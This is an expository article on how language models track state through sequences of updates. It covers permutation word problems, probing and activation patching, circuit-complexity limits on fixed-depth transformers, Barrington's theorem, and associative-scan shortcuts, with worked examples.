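# How Language Models Track State and Variable Values Through Chains of Operations

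## What state tracking is and how it is studied

State tracking is the task of working out what is true after a series of changes. People do it when they follow a story whose characters move from room to room, and computers do it when they run programs. Language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, need it for any prompt that describes changes and then asks for the outcome. Most of them are transformers, which process all parts of a text in parallel, even though the changes it describes happen one after another. Much of the research on state tracking concerns how much sequential work such a parallel design can do.

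Suppose an apple, a book and a coin lie in positions 1, 2 and 3. Someone swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, then the objects in positions 2 and 3. The row changes from apple, book, coin to book, apple, coin, and then to book, coin, apple. The same events also make a story about boxes: the apple is in Box 1, the book in Box 2 and the coin in Box 3; move the apple to Box 2 and the book to Box 1; move the apple to Box 3 and the coin to Box 2. And they make a short program:

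```
x, y, z = "apple", "book", "coin"
x, y = y, x
y, z = z, y
```

In all three versions, the *state* is the set of facts that hold after the updates so far, in this case which object is in which place. An *update* is one operation that changes the state, such as a swap, a move or an assignment. The *word problem* is the task of computing the combined effect of a sequence of updates, named after the algebraic term for a string of elements to multiply together. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the algebraic version. The possible updates form a finite set, any two in a row are equivalent to a single update in the set, and one update does nothing. A solution must reduce sequences of any length to one update. The paper's simplest example is a light switch. If 0 means "leave it" and 1 means "flip it", the sequence 0011 reduces to 0 because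 the two flips cancel.

The three versions of the apple problem end in the same state but require different work. Every move in the box story names the object that moves, so a reader who wants to find the apple can skip to the last sentence that mentions it. In the swap version, no update mentions the apple, so the reader has to follow the earlier swaps to know what position 2 held before the last one. The same is true of chess when the notation gives only the source and target square of each move. Merrill and colleagues prove their hardness result for this notation, and they note that standard notation, which also names the piece, may make tracking easier. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect that explicit names are the main reason the pretrained models they studied handle box stories differently from networks trained on bare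 permutations.

Permutation experiments usually train a network to map each action to the resulting state, which does not match the next-token prediction used to train language models. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts permutation problems into traces of interactive programming sessions, in which variable swaps alternate with print commands that reveal the state.

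### Composing two permutations

A permutation is a reordering of a set of objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes a permutation as a string of digits that give each object's new position in turn. For example, 42315 swaps the objects in positions 1 and 4 and leaves the rest in place. The paper's worked example applies 42315 and then 12534, which leaves the first two objects in place and moves the object in position 3 to 5, the one in 4 to 3 and the one in 5 to 4. The right-hand column applies the same two permutations in the opposite order.

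| | 42315 first | 12534 first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| After one permutation | D B C A E | A B D E C |
| After both | D B A E C | E B D A C |

The results differ, so order matters. A model that merely counts how often each permutation occurs cannot tell the two columns apart.

Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and the set of these reorderings is called S5. S3 is the set of six reorderings of three objects. Most of the theory uses five objects because many other tracking problems can be converted into the five-object problem, and because, according to complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot solve it.

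Some information about the result does not depend on the order of the permutations. Any permutation can be broken down into swaps of two objects, and its *parity* is odd or even according to the number of swaps. The permutation 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, while 12534 moves three objects in a circle, which takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of a sequence is the sum of the parities of its members, modulo 2, so both columns of the table end in an odd arrangement. As with the light switch, a model can find the parity by checking whether the number of odd permutations is odd. Parity alone rules out half of the 120 arrangements, so a network that has learned only to count odd permutations can look as if it has begun to track the objects. The 60 even permutations form the set A5, which Merrill and colleagues use in their experiments in place of S5.

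### Transformers and recurrent models

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. Each layer in turn computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in, so earlier results stay available unless a later layer cancels them.

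A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention head, one of several such units that work in parallel in a layer, computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, and the weights sum to 1. A head can thus learn to find, say, the previous line that assigned a value to `x`, and to copy that value forward. Information never flows backward from later tokens to earlier ones. The *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) that follows works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again. That is enough to act as a lookup table: if attention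 has brought two permutations to one position, an MLP block can supply their product. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network on short programs. The network has 12 layers of 8 heads each and a residual stream of 512 numbers per position. They describe the residual stream as addressable memory because heads can write to and read from separate parts of it.

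In a transformer, the computation in layer 5 at any position uses only the results of layer 4 at that position and earlier ones. All positions can therefore go through layer 5 at the same time, which is why transformers train so fast on parallel hardware. But it also means that one forward pass, from input to next-token scores, has as many rounds of attention as the network has layers, regardless of the length of the text. The network of Wu and colleagues has 12 rounds for a program of 16 assignments and would have 12 for a program of 1,600. If a model applied updates strictly one at a time, each update would need the state after the previous update from the layer below. Li and colleagues call this the sequential algorithm. It uses one layer per update, so a 12-layer network that relied on it could apply only about a dozen updates.

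A model can get around this limit by combining neighbouring updates in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This method, called an associative scan, takes far fewer rounds than applying the updates one at a time. The model can also write intermediate states into the text as a chain of thought, which gives it another forward pass for each new token.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has no such limit to get around. It keeps one state vector and computes the new one from the old one and the current token. With $n$ tokens it performs $n$ dependent steps, even with a single layer. The price is slow training, because no step can begin before the previous one has finished. *Linear RNNs* are a compromise. Their state changes only by a matrix multiplication and an addition,

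$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the input at position $i$ and the matrices may depend on it. Since nothing nonlinear happens between steps, one can expand the formula into a large sum of matrix products and compute many positions in parallel. Whether a linear RNN keeps the tracking ability of an ordinary RNN depends on the matrices $A_i$. Many state-space models, a popular family of recurrent designs that includes Mamba, fit this formula.

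Gated DeltaNet (GDN) is a linear RNN whose state is a matrix $S$ that works as a small key–value store. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives its update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top .$$

Here $k_t$ is a unit-length key vector, $v_t$ is the value to store under it, and $\alpha_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that lets old content fade. The write strength $\beta_t$ controls what happens to the old entry. At 0, the entry stays as it was. At 1, the bracket erases the old content along $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value in its place. At 2, which only some versions of GDN allow, the bracket flips the sign of the old content along $k_t$, and repeated flips are a natural way to track parity.

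### Recall, pointer following and updating

Three tasks often go under the name of state tracking, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

*Recall* means finding a value that never changed. For example, a prompt states that the apple is in Box 1, other sentences follow, and the model completes "Box 1 contains the". This requires binding, an internal link between the box and its content, but no update. Tests of tracking can inadvertently measure recall. In the best-known test, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, the text describes the contents of seven boxes and then operations on them. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which uses 1 to 12 operations, separates out the questions about boxes that no operation changed, because a model can answer those correctly by copying from the initial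 description. An average over both kinds of question overstates how well a model tracks change.

In *pointer following*, the value lies at the end of a chain of references. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the program is `a = 1`, `b = a`, `d = 2`, `e = d`, `c = b`, `f = e`, and the task is to find the value of `c`. The path from `c` to `b` to `a` to 1 takes three steps, or hops. The lines with `d`, `e` and `f` form a distractor chain, which is irrelevant to the answer. Pointer following is harder than recall because each lookup must finish before the next can start. However, no variable's value changes, since each is assigned only once.

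A task requires *updating* when a variable's value changes. In the program `a = 1`, `b = a`, `a = 2`, the final value of `b` is 1, because `b` copied `a` before `a` changed. A network that follows pointers perfectly will still answer 2 if it goes from `b` to `a` and then looks up the latest value of `a`.

Updates themselves differ in difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts them into four levels, with names from algebra:

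| Level | Kind of update | Example | What settles the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | write once | `let x = 4` | the only write |
| aperiodic | overwrite with a constant | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest write |
| soluble | change a variable from its own value | `x = x + 5` | every change since the last overwrite |
| general | swap variables | `x, y = y, x` | the history of every variable that the swaps connect |

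The first level tests only recall, and the second tests little more, since finding the latest write is enough. In the two upper levels, a model can ignore very little. The benchmark measures the *sensitivity* of its problems by counting the steps at which a different value could change the final result. The median was 0.08 for the two lower levels and about 0.75 for the two upper ones.

### Probes and patching

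To find out how a network arrives at its answer, researchers have to look inside it. They can train a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier, to read a quantity from the network's internal vectors. Li and colleagues, for instance, train one probe per layer to predict the current arrangement of the objects and another to predict its parity, and test both on unseen sequences. A probe's success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it, since the information might be a by-product that no later layer reads.

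A probe's failure to read a value is even weaker evidence about the network than a success. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all variables after each line of a program. At the best layer, the probes correctly read 31 percent of the assigned variables and the complete program state in only 9 percent of cases, though the network answered more than 99.9 percent of the test programs correctly. The values it needed were in the network, but they were not all in one vector in a form that a linear probe could read.

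*Activation patching* tests for use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. Run the network on one of them and save its internal vectors. Run it on the other, but overwrite a chosen vector with the saved one, and see whether the answer changes. For permutations, Li and colleagues take a "clean" sequence and a "corrupted" one that differs only in its first permutation. They measure how strongly the network prefers the clean answer to the corrupted one (LD, the difference of the two log-probabilities) and compute

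$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

A value near 1 means the patch restored the clean answer, and a value near 0 means it had no effect. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to the network on which probes had failed. They changed the number at the root of a chain, patched in vectors from the altered program, and found places along the chain where the patch made the network output the new number. This is causal evidence that those vectors carried the value the answer depended on.

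Patching clean vectors into a corrupted run shows what is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted vectors into a clean run shows what is *necessary* to keep it. If a component C needs the right input from both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this case. If either A or B is enough for C, corrupting A alone changes nothing, so A wrongly looks irrelevant. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable an important attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

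Patching also reveals only what differs between the two inputs. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can locate the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that register a question about location, because both prompts contain one.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. *Path patching* replaces only what one component passes to one other component. If head A influences the output, path patching can show whether it does so only through head B or also directly, which ordinary patching cannot distinguish. Tang and colleagues used it to trace four groups of attention heads through which a pretrained model finds the contents of a box. This kind of tracing shows how the heads are connected, but not what they compute. In the same study, the researchers needed a further experiment, in which they transplanted one group at a time, to show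 that groups with few heads in common did the same job.

### Kinds of evidence

Impossibility proofs cover every possible setting of a network's weights, which no experiment can do. Merrill and colleagues prove that common state-space models with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the S5 word problem for every sequence length, provided that a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is true. Because this result concerns the worst case and unlimited length, it does not establish whether a particular model fails at 20 swaps or at 20,000. A proof that a network can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

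Researchers study what training finds by experimenting on networks that learn a single task. They control all the task data and can compare the network with candidate algorithms worked out in advance. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and derived the probing and patching results that each algorithm should produce. They describe a match as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the network runs the algorithm. They also leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary prose.

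Causal analysis of pretrained models addresses that gap by applying the same tools to networks that learned from ordinary text and code. It requires a model that performs the task well enough for researchers to explain how it does so. For problems with several operations, Tang and colleagues turned to a model with 70 billion parameters because it performed well on them. Evidence for a mechanism found this way covers only the prompts and models tested, until someone repeats the experiment on others.

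Behavioural tests need only questions and answers, so they are the only method that works on commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders. Their results are also the easiest to misread, because scores depend heavily on the wording. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models do far better on naturalistic stories than earlier box tests had suggested, and disputes the earlier conclusion that the ability requires billions of parameters and extra training on code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents the same underlying sequence in six formats, including integer code, people in rooms and spreadsheet cells. On write-once problems, small pretrained models scored almost perfectly when the updates were "magic numbers" scattered through an essay, but close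 to chance when the same updates filled cells in a spreadsheet.

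## Theory: what a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps in a forward pass does not grow with the length of the text. Whether this limits state tracking depends on how much of the tracking can happen in parallel. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of reorderings. A fixed-depth transformer can track three or four objects this way, at least in an idealized form.

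### Circuits as a measure of parallel time

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits it receives, and the answer comes out at the other end. The *size* of the circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to running time on a machine with unlimited processors. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$.

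*NC1* and *TC0* are two classes of problems that such families can solve. In both, the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$, so doubling the input length adds only a few levels. In TC0, the depth must stay the same at every length, but the circuits may use *threshold gates*, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least $k$ of them (or at most $k$) are 1. The value of $k$ can differ from gate to gate.

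Parity is in both classes. A circuit of two-input gates can compare the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 bits. With threshold gates, a few levels are enough at any length. For four bits, let $T_k$ be 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are 1. The number of ones is odd exactly when at least three of the four values $T_1$, not-$T_2$, $T_3$ and not-$T_4$ are 1. For the input 1011, these values are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the number of ones is odd. For 1010, they are 1, 0, 0, 1, so it is even. A longer input needs more of these gates side by side, but no more levels.

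A circuit of two-input gates with depth proportional to $\log n$ can replace any threshold gate, so NC1 contains everything in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written TC0 ≠ NC1.

If a circuit family could use an unrelated circuit for each input length, it could have the answers to an undecidable problem wired in. A *uniform* family rules this out because a program with only about $\log n$ bits of memory must be able to print the circuit for length $n$.

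### Transformers as threshold circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers of fixed depth and *logarithmic precision* can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Logarithmic precision means that every intermediate value uses at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ is a constant. That is enough to store the index of any position in the text, but too little to store the whole text in one vector.

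The proof translates the transformer into a circuit layer by layer. A value of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible settings, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete lookup table for any function of it, using three levels of gates. The circuit uses lookup tables for every operation that involves only one or two positions, including the match between a query and a key and an entire MLP block, and it performs these operations for all positions at once.

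What remains is the sums in attention, which run over up to $n$ positions. This is the step that needs threshold gates, which can add $n$ numbers of this size (with rounding) in some constant depth $s$. Each transformer layer requires three rounds of lookup tables and two sums, one to normalize the attention weights and one to average the values. With three more levels for the input, a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

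$$3 + (9 + 2s)\,d .$$

The formula does not contain $n$, so the circuit has the same depth for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program with logarithmic memory can print these circuits, which makes the family uniform.

The lookup tables can hold any function, so the limit applies however the attention weights are computed and whatever the model learns in training. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Their result covers a single forward pass, so it does not apply to a model that reads its own output back in, as in a chain of thought.

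### Barrington's theorem

The S5 word problem is in NC1 because an associative scan reduces a sequence of $n$ permutations to one in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. It is also as hard as any problem in NC1, by Barrington's theorem.

*Bounded Width Branching Programs* (Barrington, 1986) proves that a machine with only five states can solve every problem in NC1 by following a fixed list of instructions whose length is polynomial in the input length. Each instruction reads one input bit and changes the machine's state in one of two ways, depending on the bit. The result holds even when every instruction only permutes the five states. One problem in NC1 is deciding whether most of the input bits are 1. Borodin and colleagues had conjectured that this would require an exponentially long list for any machine whose number of states stays the same as the input grows, because such a machine cannot store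 a count.

The proof encodes truth values as permutations. Suppose A and B are two parts of a circuit, each with its own sequence of updates. A's updates combine to give a permutation $\gamma$ if A outputs 1, and no change if A outputs 0. B's updates do the same with a permutation $\delta$. The proof joins these into a longer sequence that applies A's updates, then B's, then a version of A's that produces the inverse $\gamma^{-1}$, then a version of B's that produces $\delta^{-1}$.

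| Output of A | Output of B | Permutations carried out | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no change |
| 1 | 0 | $\gamma, \gamma^{-1}$ | no change |
| 0 | 1 | $\delta, \delta^{-1}$ | no change |
| 1 | 1 | $\gamma, \delta, \gamma^{-1}, \delta^{-1}$ | the commutator of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ |

The *commutator* of two permutations is the result of alternating them and their inverses in this way. It differs from "no change" whenever the order of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ matters. The long sequence therefore has an effect only if A and B both output 1, so it computes "A and B". Appending $\gamma^{-1}$ to A's sequence computes "not A", because it turns $\gamma$ into no change and no change into $\gamma^{-1}$. Any circuit of two-input gates can be built from these two operations.

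The output of one gate must also work as the input to the next. Let $\gamma$ move the objects around the ring 1→2→3→4→5→1 and $\delta$ around the ring 1→3→5→4→2→1. Their commutator moves them around 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is also a ring of all five. Renumbering the positions turns any such ring into any other, so the same construction works at every later gate. Each "and" makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth $d$ becomes a sequence of about $4^d$ updates. For a depth of $c \log_2 n$ this is $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in $n$.

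Any problem in NC1 can thus be converted to an S5 word problem just by looking up one bit per instruction and writing down the matching permutation. This makes the S5 word problem *NC1-complete*. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

### Three objects, four objects and five

With three objects, the trick fails after one round. The commutator of two reorderings either rotates all three objects or leaves them in place. The order of two rotations does not matter, so their commutator changes nothing and the signal disappears. With four objects, the trick lasts one round longer. The commutators of the 24 reorderings are among the 12 even ones, whose own commutators belong to a set of four, and the order in which any two of those four are applied does not matter. A group is *soluble* if taking commutators repeatedly eventually leaves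 only the identity. S5 is not soluble, because its commutators make up the 60 even reorderings, A5, and the commutators of A5 make up A5 again. Barrington extends his theorem to all non-soluble groups, of which A5 is the smallest.

Counting solves the word problem for any soluble group. For example, every reordering of three objects at the corners of a triangular card is a turn of the card, a flip, or both. A clockwise turn has the opposite effect while the card is face down. The final arrangement therefore depends on the number of flips modulo 2 and the sum of the turns modulo 3, where a turn's sign is reversed if it follows an odd number of flips. Threshold gates can find all the signs in parallel and then compute both sums, all in constant depth. Barrington proves the general result that constant-depth circuits that can count modulo $g$ solve the word problem of any soluble group with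 $g$ members.

The number of possible states does not determine how hard a problem is. Merrill and colleagues compare three groups with 60 members each: addition modulo 60, the even reorderings of four objects combined with a counter modulo 5, and A5. The order of operations matters in both the second group and A5, but only A5 has an NC1-complete word problem.

### The result and its conditions

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can correctly compute the result of every sequence of permutations of five objects. Finding where a single object ends up is no easier, because doing this for each of the five objects would give the whole arrangement.

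The condition matters because, as Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC0 and generalized perfectly to harder cases, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

Like the proof about state-space models, the result concerns solving a problem at every input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might solve the same problems easily when $n$ is small. If a large model loses track after 20 swaps, its training is a more likely cause than the limit the theorem describes.

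The theorem concerns only perfect solutions, so a transformer that made one mistake in a billion sequences would not contradict it. For permutations, however, a method that succeeds on 99 percent of random sequences can be converted into one that solves any sequence with high probability. The conversion inserts a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, merges the inserted permutations into the updates on either side, and adds one more random permutation at the end. The new sequence looks completely random, but undoing the final permutation in its result gives the answer to the original sequence. The method is run on several sequences randomized in this way, and the most common answer is taken. Long random sequences are therefore about as hard as the worst ones. The argument does not carry over to stories and programs written by people, which are far from random.

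### The Krohn–Rhodes decomposition and the four levels

Every member of a group has an inverse, so groups do not cover updates that cannot be undone, such as the assignment `x = 2`, which erases the old value of `x`. A *monoid* is any set of updates that meets the conditions of the word problem, whether or not the updates have inverses.

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of simple machines can simulate any finite monoid. The first machine reads the updates, and each later machine also reads the current states of the machines before it. For the triangular card, one machine counts flips modulo 2, and a second counts turns modulo 3, forward or backward depending on the state of the first. The decomposition resembles the factorization of a number into primes, except that a monoid can have more than one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*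 defines its four levels by the machines the cascade needs.

| Level | Line of code | Machines in the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | latches, which change once and then stay as they are |
| aperiodic | `x = 2`, for a variable that already has a value | flip-flops, which hold the last value written |
| soluble | `x = (x + 5) % N` | flip-flops and counters modulo a prime |
| general | `x, y = y, x` | any of these, and groups such as A5 that do not break down further |

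In an r-trivial problem, once an update changes the state, no later updates can restore the earlier state. In an aperiodic problem, repeating the same update eventually has no further effect. For example, running `x = 2` a second time changes nothing. A counter modulo 3 is not aperiodic, because repeated increments cycle through the same three values forever. The swaps in the code for the top level reach that level only when they involve at least five variables, since swaps of three or four variables form a soluble group.

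### Precision and the transformer's place in the hierarchy

All soluble problems are in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no other finite word problem is in TC0, so transformers with logarithmic precision cannot go beyond the third level. How close a transformer comes to this limit depends on its numerical precision and its type of attention. *Softmax* attention, the standard kind, gives every position some weight and gives better matches exponentially more. *Averaging hard attention* is an idealization that divides all the weight equally among the best matches. The paper combines earlier results with its own to place four versions of the transformer among the levels.

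| Precision | Attention | Word problems it can solve at every length |
|---|---|---|
| fixed: the same number of bits at every length | softmax | the r-trivial ones |
| mixed: fixed, except inside the attention sum | softmax | some aperiodic ones, but not all |
| logarithmic | softmax | at most the soluble ones; whether all of them is unknown |
| logarithmic | averaging hard | exactly the soluble ones |

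The last two rows assume the conjecture. At fixed precision, a head can still detect whether a certain token has occurred anywhere in the text, which is all a latch requires. Fixed precision does limit counting, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions gives each a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough. Which problems a fixed-precision model can solve also depends on the details of rounding. The paper cites work by Nowak and colleagues in which the model can solve some aperiodic problems because it adds floating-point numbers from left to right.

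To handle overwriting, the model only needs to find the latest write. A hard-attention head can do this by giving each write a score that rises slightly with its position and selecting the highest. A softmax head averages the writes instead, and writes with nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. The old value therefore mixes with the new one unless the differences between scores grow with the length of the text.

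To show that averaging hard attention reaches the third level, the paper builds each machine out of layers. A flip-flop takes one layer and a counter modulo a prime takes eight. To add a list of ones and twos modulo 3, one head counts the ones and another counts the twos, the following layers reduce both counts modulo 3, and an MLP block combines them. With 40 ones and 25 twos, both remainders are 1, and $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$, which is 0 modulo 3. Stacking the layers for all the machines produces the cascade. The depth therefore depends on the problem but not on the length of the input. The GDN version that allows write strengths up to 2 covers all four levels, even at fixed precision.

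The first row of the table is too pessimistic for real models on texts of ordinary length, even though these models use a fixed number of bits. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. Numbering those positions takes 11 bits, fewer than the 16 of a common number format, so fixed precision is hard to distinguish from logarithmic precision at that length. At a million tokens, a position number takes 20 bits, and the difference begins to matter.

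### Sensitivity and the difficulty of learning

Whether training finds the weights that solve a problem depends partly on the problem's *sensitivity*. For an input $x$ of length $n$ and a function $f$, it is the number of single changes that alter the correct output,

$$s(f, x) = \left|\{\, i : f(x^{(i)}) \neq f(x) \,\}\right| ,$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The parity of 1,001 bits has sensitivity 1,001 for every input, because any flip reverses the answer. The question of whether most bits are 1 has sensitivity 0 if 600 of them are, since no single flip can change the majority. For longer alphabets one counts the positions where some other symbol would change the output.

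Sensitivity separates the aperiodic word problems from the rest of the hierarchy. In aperiodic problems, the share of positions that matter shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, whereas in all others sensitivity grows in proportion to the length. The boundary between overwriting a variable and updating it from its own value therefore also separates low sensitivity from high. To see where real code falls, the paper measured programs from CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, and found one cluster with very high sensitivity and another with very low. It concludes that understanding code requires the upper levels of the hierarchy. That is plausible, but the mathematical link concerns how sensitivity grows with length, so a high value for one short program does not show that the program is periodic.

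Attention handles sensitive functions badly because it averages. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers whose heads each attend to a single best match cannot compute even the majority of $n$ bits. A transformer with softmax attention can, but Hahn found that changing one input symbol then affects the output less as the input grows. Suppose a head averages 1,000 bits. The average is 0.500 with 500 ones, 0.501 with 501, and 0.502 with 502. To compute parity, the later layers must output even, odd, even for these averages and keep alternating across the whole range. This requires large, precisely set weights, and weights set for 1,000 bits are wrong for 2,000, where the steps between averages are half as large.

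Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that, on long inputs, transformers that compute highly sensitive functions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, where a slight change to the weights stops the transformer from computing the function. Training adjusts weights in small steps and is more likely to end up in the much larger regions where the transformer computes a less sensitive function. This would explain why transformers struggle to learn parity even though it is in TC0.

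A transformer that fails to learn S5 may therefore be failing for the same reason as one that fails to learn parity, so its failure is weak evidence for the complexity argument. A better test is to compare A5 with solvable groups of the same size, because their word problems are all highly sensitive to the input but only A5's is NC1-complete.

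## Theory: how a few layers can process many steps

Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 rearranges the items in the same way, whatever the items are. A network can therefore combine updates from the middle of a sequence without first computing the state they act on. Because it can do this in many places at once, a transformer with 12 layers can apply far more than 12 updates.

### One layer per update

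In the sequential algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, position $t$ keeps its update $a_t$ until layer $t$, where it reads the finished state from position $t-1$, applies $a_t$, and keeps the result through all later layers.

Ten layers, rather than 100, could process 100 updates if each layer's MLP block had memorized the result of every possible run of ten updates. But five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are $120^{10}$ possible runs of ten, or about $6 \times 10^{20}$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) does not consider such solutions. It defines a *shortcut* as any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and looks for shortcuts of moderate width.

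### The associative scan

Composition is associative, which means that $(ab)(cd)$ equals $((ab)c)d$. The updates must stay in order, but a network may group them as it likes. The associative scan uses this freedom to double the length of the groups in every layer. Each position starts with its own update, $h_{t,0} = a_t$, and then follows the rule

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1} ,$$

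where the left factor acts first. After layer $l$, position $t$ holds the product of the last $2^l$ updates, $a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$. A position with fewer than $2^l$ updates up to and including its own holds the product of all of them and keeps it.

The table runs the scan on eight reorderings of three objects, written as before with digits that give each object's new position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
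|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 213 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 312 | 321 | 213 | 132 |
| Round 1: last two | 213 | 321 | 321 | 213 | 123 | 132 | 312 | 312 |
| Round 2: last four | 213 | 321 | 231 | 312 | 321 | 312 | 312 | 321 |
| Round 3: last eight | 213 | 321 | 231 | 312 | 231 | 213 | 123 | 132 |

In round 1, position 8 combines 213 with 132. The first object moves to place 2 and then to place 3, the second moves to place 1 and stays there, and the third stays in place 3 and then moves to place 2, which gives 312. Round 2 combines this with the product at position 6, and round 3 combines the result with the product at position 4. The last row contains the state after each of the eight updates. The scan is faster than working from left to right because it takes only three rounds, but it uses 17 compositions instead of seven.

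In layer $l$ of a transformer, an attention head can fetch the vector from $2^{l-1}$ positions back, and the MLP block can look up the product of the fetched and current updates. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an update. The network stores each update as a map that lists the next state for each current state. Applying one map after another gives a map of the same size, even when the updates erase information, as `x = 2` does. For an automaton with $q$ states, the vector size is proportional to $q$ and the MLP width to $q^2$, while the depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

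### Three objects in constant depth

For soluble problems, the depth does not need to grow. With three objects, a *turn* moves every object one place to the right and the last object to the front (231), and a *flip* swaps the first two positions (213). Every reordering of three objects consists of zero, one or two turns, followed by at most one flip. For example, 132 is one turn and then a flip. It is enough to count flips modulo 2 and turns modulo 3, as with the triangular card.

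A turn again changes sign after an odd number of flips. If update $t$ has $k_t$ turns and $f_t$ flips, the whole sequence amounts to $K$ turns followed by $F$ flips, where

$$K = \sum_t (-1)^{f_1 + \dots + f_{t-1}}\, k_t \bmod 3 , \qquad F = \sum_t f_t \bmod 2 .$$

Here are the eight updates from the scan again:

| Update | 213 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 312 | 321 | 213 | 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
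| Turns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips so far, before this update | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Turns with sign | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

The signed turns add up to 4, which is 1 modulo 3, and the five flips have the same effect as one. One turn followed by a flip gives 132, the same result as the scan. Two layers can do this calculation for a text of any length. A head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly to count the flips, and a head in the second adds the signed turns. The network never computes the arrangement after one update in order to find the arrangement after the next.

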